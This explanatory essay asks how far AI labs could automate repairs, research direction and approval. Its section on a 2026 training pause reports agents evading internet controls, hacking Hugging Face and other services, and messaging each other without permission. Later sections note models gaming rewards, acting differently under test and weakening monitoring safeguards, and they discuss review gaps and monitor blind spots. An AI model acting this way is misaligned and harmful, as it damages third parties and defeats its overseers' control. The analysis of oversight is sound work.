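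Restarting a failed training job does not repair the broken hardware. The open-source project LLM360 trained its K2 model on 60 servers with eight GPUs each and kept four more servers as spares, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Hardware failed almost every week, and the team then swapped in a spare and restarted the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Without repairs, one failure a week would have used up the spares in about a month.

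The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how long a data centre could run with nobody inside. Llama 3 was trained on about 2,000 servers, and Meta attributed some 327 unexpected stops in 54 days, about 78 per cent of the total, to hardware. Even if every hardware fault had permanently disabled a different server, about 330 spares would have been enough to finish the run. A year at that rate would take about 2,200 spares, more than the number of servers in the run. A lab could therefore plausibly train one model with nobody in the building, but going without repairs for years would be very wasteful.

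Spare servers don't help if cooling or power fails for all of them at once. Meta found that midday heat changed the speed of training by 1 to 2 per cent. When all the chips started or stopped together, power use could suddenly rise or fall by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid.

Meta's figures do not include the technicians who replaced parts, but the repair work was probably modest. If each hardware fault took an hour to fix, repairs would take about six hours a day, though covering every shift would require four or five people. If a GPU earned $2 an hour, the cluster would bring in about $33,000 an hour, while the technician on duty would cost $60. Replacing that technician would therefore save very little, as on other expensive production lines.

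In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) argues that physical tasks could keep people employed long after computers take over mental work, because perception and movement need so much more computing. In Bara's example, a physical task needs 10 million times as much computing as a mental one, and the supply of computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. Computers could then do all the mental work after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92. These numbers are illustrative, and the estimate for physical work depends heavily on the growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, that estimate would fall to about 27 years. A data centre is also easier for robots to work in than most workplaces, because its owner can design the racks and servers to suit them, as Fanuc did with its motors.

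### Crashed runs and broken code

Until recently, people often had to restart the software as well as replace the chips. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted training jobs by hand, because their tools could not recover automatically. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) described a team that still had to resubmit its job after every error. The team's cluster was brand new, which made faulty GPUs more likely.

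Automatic recovery follows a fixed sequence that doesn't need an AI agent. A watchdog program detects that a chip has stopped responding, other software replaces that server with a spare, and the job reloads its last checkpoint. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteRobust, a system for handling such faults, kept 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97 per cent of the time over three months. It also reports that the system detected 44,184 failures in that period, or about one every three minutes. The two figures can hardly describe the same job, because each recovery would have had to take about five seconds. The failure count probably includes other jobs or faults too small to stop one.

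About 13 per cent of those failures gave no explicit signal, so a recovery system that waited for an alarm would have missed them. At Meta, one slow chip could hold back thousands of others while appearing to work normally. Meta built tools to rank the possible causes, and checking the top few was usually enough to find the slow chip. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without an error message, is worse because training can continue with the wrong results. It caused six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate of one such event every week or two during training of its Gemini models.

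Agents are most useful for problems that nobody has scripted a fix for, such as an experiment that crashes because of a bug in its own code. OpenAI's researchers already take many of these problems to agents instead of colleagues, judging by the decline in posts to their help channel. But people still have to step in often. The factory formula helps show how far agents are from working without human help.

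### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35 per cent of the roughly six-hour tasks without intervention, compared with the 21 per cent that a constant fault rate would imply. By the formula, a three-hour task has 0.78 expected faults and a six-hour task has 1.05, so doubling the length raises expected faults by 35 per cent, whereas a constant rate would raise them by 100 per cent. The March figures give a 39 per cent increase, so the pattern is probably not a fluke of one month.

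The difference matters most for longer work. Here are three ways to extend the figures to a 40-hour task:

| Assumption | 3 hours | 6 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, matched to the six-hour figure | 59% | 35% | 0.1% |
| Each doubling of length adds 35% more faults | 46% | 35% | 9% |
| About a third of tasks never go wrong; the rest have a constant fault rate | 46% | 35% | 32% |

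The last two rows fit both of OpenAI's October figures, but their predictions for a week's work differ by a factor of more than three. In the third row, the agents are no better at long tasks in general, but they complete the ones that suit them. The important question for a lab would then be whether anyone could tell in advance which tasks suit the agents.

The gap may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate, rather than agents becoming steadier the longer they work. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The time bands are also wide. If most tasks in the shorter band took three and a half hours and most in the longer band took four and a half, a constant rate would predict 37 per cent, and the gap would disappear. Because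 the hours measure a person's time, the figures cannot show whether an agent makes more mistakes as it runs.

These success rates are for research tasks in general, and the repairs that a script cannot handle are probably harder than average. With a 46 per cent chance of fixing each of Llama 3's three difficult interruptions, agents would have fixed all three only about one time in ten.

### The training pause of 2026

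Misbehavior by an AI agent can be harder to notice than a crash, which stops the run. The agent may keep working and even earn a higher score, so people can miss the fault for weeks.

In 2026, staff at OpenAI repaired a fault without finding its cause. During cybersecurity tests in July, the company's AI agents got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several chances to stop them sooner. One team saw agents communicating without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not realize how significant this was. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff made security fixes, rebuilt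 the service and restarted the tests, but within days the agents were communicating again.

On 19 July an automatic security alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day they connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, a type of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

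In an automated factory, this would be called an exception. People had to work out what had happened and what could safely restart. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff went through the affected workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

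Diagnosing the problem took more than reading an error message. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to finish it. Earlier training had also rewarded some cheating. Restarting the same model on the same test would have changed neither the unsolved tasks nor the effects of that training. OpenAI's remedies included training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

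The lab kept running during the pause. In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on a model called Astra, and the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI tracked fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. A lab with several projects can keep working when one of them has a fault, much like a shop with independent lathes. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

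Better monitoring could have shortened the episode. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. The monitors use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity they check. Their most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to Toyota's jidoka, since the default is to stop and a person then looks for the cause. OpenAI eventually wants severe faults to trigger an automatic shutdown, but people would still have to diagnose them.

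### How few flagged sessions people review

People see very little of what AI agents do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected figures from AI companies for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 agent sessions a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's monitors passed on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions for review.

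A low share may be acceptable, because most flags may be false alarms and other AI systems filter and summarize them before people review any. But the 50 reviews then depend on how well that filter works. Even if they were a random sample and all 50 proved harmless, about 6 per cent of the flags, or 6,000 a week, could still be serious. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human reviews, and OpenAI lists standards for its reviewers' reliability as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws to see how many both the monitors and the people miss, as American airports do by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-rays.

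Reviewing so few sessions is partly a choice. Reviewing 100,000 flags a week at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, the full-time work of roughly 200 people. A company could hire that many reviewers, but they would probably find the work tedious and miss things, as people do in vigilance experiments.

Speed is the other constraint. In one OpenAI incident described by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A burst of alarms would be much harder to handle. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear, though a company would surely assign more staff in an emergency.

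### Could agents take over the remaining repairs?

A tested software patch can go to every server at once, whereas a technician who frees a sticking feeder in a factory has fixed only that feeder. Faults in a model's behaviour may also be correctable this way. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident to see whether models would exceed their permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the test covers a fault that OpenAI had already diagnosed. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests and behaving differently in them, so GPT-6 Astra may still exceed its scope in real work.

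AI agents that do repairs also improve faster than any human maintenance crew can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, found that the length of tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. OpenAI's March and October figures fit that rate. If it continued, and if faults arrived at a constant rate, agents that now need help about once in six hours of work would need it about once in 40 hours in less than two years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A lab may therefore struggle to tell when its agents are good enough to work without a technician on call.

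But new faults keep appearing because the lab keeps changing. *TrainMover* points out that training hardware needs frequent fixes because it uses the latest designs. Each new model can also misbehave in ways its predecessor could not. Suppose a lab has 10,000 familiar faults a month and agents fix 99.9 per cent of them, leaving ten for people. If five unfamiliar faults also need a person, people handle 15. If agents then miss only a tenth as many familiar faults, people still handle six. To take over the five unfamiliar ones, agents would have to diagnose problems that nobody had seen before. In October, after the summer's repairs, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

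The people on call may also be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. In an OpenAI survey reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. That hypothetical choice is weak evidence of lost skill, but it suggests the work would be hard if a fault forced the company to switch the agents off. People can pause a training run while they relearn what they need, but only if the stop works, and in July the agents were already active on other companies' systems.

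Shared faults are the strongest reason to keep people involved. The fault that stops a lathe doesn't also disable the technician who repairs it, but a lab might use one model, or close relatives of it, to do research, monitor the research and repair faults. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. Monitor and agent could then fail together, as Toyota's two servers did. A lab could reduce this risk by using a separately developed model for repairs, but someone would still have to check whether the two models fail independently.

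## Would a fully automated AI lab still need people to redesign, set direction and approve?

Lights-out factories leave redesign to people. An AI lab's product is the design of its next model, so redesign is the first job a fully automated lab would have to take over.

An AI lab's product can also help improve the lab. Fanuc's robots have built other robots for decades, but people supply the drawings, so the new robots are only as good as those drawings. An AI agent that finds a more efficient way to train models helps produce a better agent, which can then look for the next improvement.

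### Work that people do better and work that they reserve

People can keep a task because AI does it worse, or because a law, a company policy or an owner reserves it for them. Engineers at OpenAI still write inference code because agents there succeed at only a quarter of such tasks. The decision to release a new model is reserved for people if company leaders must approve it even when an AI could judge the risks better. If a much better model arrived tomorrow, engineers might stop writing inference code within a week, but the release procedure would stay the same until someone with the power to change it did so.

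*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, separates three questions: which stages a system carries out itself, who has the authority to choose or stop a line of work, and who is responsible for errors. It warns that people may be steering a system that looks automated. Human control can also be only apparent, as when a person signs every decision but always follows the agent's recommendation.

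The two reasons often overlap. A company may reserve a decision for people only because it doesn't yet trust AI to make it, and will probably drop that rule soon after it does trust AI. How much direction-setting stays with people therefore depends partly on how good AI already is at making the choices researchers make.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the effort and what the results mean. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of taste that applies after someone has chosen the problem. They wrote eight new research tasks, on subjects like selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. In every attempt, the same separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with a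 limit of 40 hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's score, called its compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

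Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3, which is like reaching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with 14 months before that.

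Models are getting to good results sooner, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly. Measured against the expert's final score, regardless of the time taken, it doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the submissions for originality. Most combined or tuned published methods, and none contained a structural component missing from the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't prove that invention still requires people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent much.

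Humans had a clearer advantage in judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same training run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. If repeats differ by two points, a one-point gain may be luck, and a lab could waste a much larger run by building on it.

All eight tasks came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so they might have slowed down too.

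### Choosing the question

Choosing the research problem is harder to test. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language models and asked for small experiments that might open a larger line of research. For each paper, each model proposed five experiments alone and five as a team. Another agent then ran nearly all of the 415 proposals, including those the models had ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

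The auditors and two AI judges of novelty rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of. About 5 per cent of all the experiments opened a new direction. The models also tended to propose similar ideas. For one paper, all four larger models proposed the same check first, whether working alone or as a team.

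The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But taking the first experiment a model had written down worked about as well as using the model's own choice. Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, and AI made every judgement of quality, so the study does not show that people would choose better.

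Poor choices matter less when experiments are cheap. At the average prices Kanke reports, proposing and running all 415 experiments cost about $1,600, so a lab could run every one and choose based on the results. A researcher's judgement saves the most money on training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, because a lab cannot try every option at that scale.

Many AI researchers expected this division. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, a view that fits Kanke's results better. But the interviews are more than a year old, and the best models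 have since overtaken TasteVal's experts at choosing experiments.

*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) reports a similar split at a Chinese research group that trained a fairly small language model with agents working at every stage. Nine core contributors each rated the agents' autonomy in 11 kinds of work on a scale from 1 to 5. They then agreed on level 4 for running and monitoring experiments and for deployment, meaning that agents plan and carry out the work within objectives set by people. They gave level 2, where agents follow procedures that people specify, to designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithms. No contributor rated either design task above 3, and only one of the 99 ratings was a 5.

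These are opinions from one team, and researchers may be slow to see their own speciality as automatable. But the opinions describe a whole project, including work that no benchmark covers. Agents also made some design improvements by themselves. They studied how data moved through the group's storage system and changed the training software to match, which made training substantially faster.

Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded them as it would an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. By November the newer Fable 5.2 had reached 82 per cent, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task.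 In research, the models reused existing ideas, accepted their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

A score of 82 per cent does not mean that AI could do 82 per cent of the job, because if a report gets most details right but misses the main finding, someone has to go through the whole analysis again. Even so, a gain of 17 points in under a month suggests that the remaining gap could close quickly. In a similar attempt in February, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own job to AI, which failed on every task.

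### What a few human decisions add

A lab deciding whether to give up human direction would want to know how much that direction improves its agents' work. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of involving people in an automated system that turns a research idea into a finished paper. The study tested each one on the same ten machine-learning topics and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10 for quality.

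| When the system received guidance | Valid papers from ten topics | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 |
| At the boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 |
| At every one of 23 stages | 10 | 5 |
| Only before the experiments | 8 | 3 |
| Only after the experiments | 6 | 3 |
| At six important decisions, before and after the experiments | 8 | 7 |

The published acceptance rates, which exclude topics that produced no valid paper, are 25 per cent with no guidance, 87.5 per cent with guidance at the important decisions and 50 per cent with approval at every stage. Counting all ten topics narrows the gap between the last two to seven papers against five, which is weak evidence for a theory. The paper also gives two different figures, 6 and 19, for how often guidance was given in the best arrangement.

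On one topic, the system had to compare methods of cross-validation, a way of testing a model on data held back from its training. Without guidance, it produced a paper that reported zero error for all eight methods. An automatic check passed these numbers because the system had in fact measured them. When guided to check that the methods gave different results, the system ran a usable comparison, and its score rose from 4 to 8.

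However, Liu and colleagues scripted the guidance in advance rather than having a live researcher give it, so the experiment measures how much good, well-timed advice helps. A stronger model might have given itself the same advice, or an engineer could add it permanently to the system's checklist. The system also ran on GPT-5.3-codex, which newer models have overtaken. The results suggest that some decisions matter far more than others, but they are weaker evidence that people will always have to make those decisions.

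### Amdahl's law and the last human steps

Even a small amount of human work can limit how fast a lab moves. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend five choosing the direction and approving steps, while everything else waits for them. If agents do the other 95 days' work s times faster, Amdahl's law gives:

speed-up = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s)

| Speed of the agents' part | Length of the project | Speed-up | People's share of the time |
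|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 days | 1 | 5% |
| 10 times faster | 14.5 days | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 times faster | 6 days | 17 | 84% |
| Instant | 5 days | 20 | 100% |

As long as the people's part takes five days, the project can't run more than 20 times faster, however fast the agents become. Once the agents are 100 times faster, making them another ten times faster saves less than a day. Cutting the people's part to one day saves four days and raises the project's overall speed-up from 17 times to 51 times.

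This gives a lab the opposite incentive from a factory's. A factory gains almost nothing by removing the last technicians from an expensive production line, because they cost little and keep it running. The last researchers in a lab may cost little too, but all the other work has to wait for them. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a lab therefore gains more from each step it automates than from the one before, and that competition between companies adds to the pressure. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

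The pressure to remove people is uneven, though, because some human steps cause little delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a large training run can take three months or more. If leaders take two days to approve a 90-day run, removing the approval step shortens the 92-day process by about 2 per cent. A researcher who has to answer an agent every hour holds up far more work. A person who chooses the next experiment while the current one is running may not delay anything.

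Amdahl's law therefore predicts that labs will automate frequent small decisions first and leave the rare large ones to people the longest. It doesn't imply that every slow step needs automating, since some may be unnecessary. After Tesla's experience with Model 3 production, Musk concluded that engineers should delete unnecessary steps before automating anything, and a lab might likewise find that half of its review meetings never change a decision.

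### Will AI set the direction too?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to take over researchers' work soon. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. In November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. Before November, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

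They changed their minds because of METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But that estimate has a wide range and covers only well-specified tasks, so it is a weak basis for a forecast about open-ended research.

The best argument for the forecast is that direction-setting is a skill that the lab's own product can improve. Agents can already improve the tools they work with. Liu and colleagues' system, for example, stores lessons from its failures for later projects. Removing that memory lowered average quality from 5.62 to 5.14 out of 10. A lab can go further and train a new model on what the old one learned. It can also try far more ideas than people could, which makes up for some bad choices.

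Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, explain how this might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which produces still better AI, but each further improvement tends to be harder to find. They cite estimates that, in three areas of AI research, the effect of the larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty. If that continued and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

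That calculation starts after AI has taken over all the research, so it can't be evidence that AI will learn to set the direction. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They also say that limited computing power, limited data and training time could slow progress.

The forecasters define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. A lab could pass that point and still do better with both people and AI. It could drop people without losing anything only if AI alone did as well as AI with human direction, which is closer to the comparison in the AutoResearchClaw experiment.

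Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue instead, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities. They take automated AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

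The case for this view is strong where nobody can score the answer. Training can reward a model for a program that passes its tests, but a choice of research direction may take a year to prove right, and the lab never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Epoch's tests and the drop in TasteVal when the score was hidden both support this view. Kanke also cites a study by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that found agents were weak at judging when they had enough evidence.

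Hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers of both models in TasteVal, but at the recent rate of progress, models would make up that loss in about three months. Their ability to predict the result of an experiment is improving slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, on the current trend, models won't close 90 per cent of the gap to the best possible predictions until October 2030. Neither trend shows how quickly models are getting better at choosing which problems to work on.

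Institutions also slow change less inside an AI lab than elsewhere. A hospital that adopts AI has to satisfy patients, insurers and regulators, while a lab can decide on its own to change how it does research and has staff who know AI well. The argument Kapoor and his co-authors make about organizations is therefore more convincing for AI's effects on the economy than for the work inside the company that builds it.

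On present evidence, AI is likely to take over choosing experiments for a known goal before other parts of direction-setting. It could later take over choosing the goal, but no test yet measures that ability well enough to support a date as precise as 2027. Owners may want to keep that choice anyway, because they decide what the lab is for. A board could still direct the lab by meeting for two days a year to set a budget and a few priorities, even if agents made every decision between meetings.

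### When is approval a real task?

Pistillo and colleagues define authorization as approving decisions that, if wrong, would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. Examples are starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. They report that senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make these decisions at the leading companies. In one Anthropic project, by contrast, agents designed every experiment and people did little besides set the direction.

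People have good reasons to keep authorization even if AI becomes better at it on average. An AI that approves its own successor may share the successor's faults, and Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could deliberately corrupt the next. Even models without such goals can judge their own work poorly. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A human approver can also be held responsible, and large approvals take up little of the lab's time as long as they are rare.

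A signature alone provides none of this protection. Approval is a real decision when the approver has time to look for reasons to refuse, information from a source other than the system requesting approval, and the power to enforce a refusal. At Greenwald's machine shop, whoever drove in to press start did necessary work but decided nothing, because Greenwald had already found the fault and reloaded the program. A safety officer who reads an agent's one-page summary and clicks "approve" may be in much the same position.

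Adding approval steps doesn't necessarily give people more control. In the AutoResearchClaw experiment, guidance at all 23 stages produced no more accepted papers than guidance at three, because most of it was simply approval of what the system had done. The speed and volume of agents' work also push reviewers at AI companies towards simply approving it. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company admitting that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

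A long run of approvals doesn't show whether the approver is paying attention. If one proposal in 100 has a serious flaw, even a perfect reviewer has a 13 per cent chance of approving 200 in a row. A company could better measure how many flaws a reviewer catches by planting some.

Whether approval pays for itself depends on what share of the wasteful runs the approver catches. Suppose approving a run takes two days and leaves 16,000 chips waiting, each worth $2 an hour. If nothing else can use the chips, the delay costs about $1.5 million. If other projects use 85 per cent of the capacity, as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra, the delay costs about $230,000. Suppose also that one run in 100 would waste $50 million. If the approver catches half of these, approval saves an average of $250,000 per run, slightly more than the $230,000 delay costs. If the approver catches only one in ten,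 approval saves $50,000 per run, and a company that looked only at its own costs would drop it.

That sum leaves out harm to everyone else, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. Such harm is the main reason for governments to require approval instead of leaving it to companies. Field and colleagues quote a declaration from a meeting in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". But the declaration doesn't bind companies, and existing law requires less. According to Chan and colleagues, mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

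The researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed on whether fixed limits would work. One objection was that the more precisely a rule defines its threshold, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a law might require a person to approve every new training run above a certain size. A lab could legally avoid needing approval by repeatedly improving an existing model with smaller amounts of training. Several of the sceptics preferred mandatory reporting, which could at least show outsiders how often approvers refuse.
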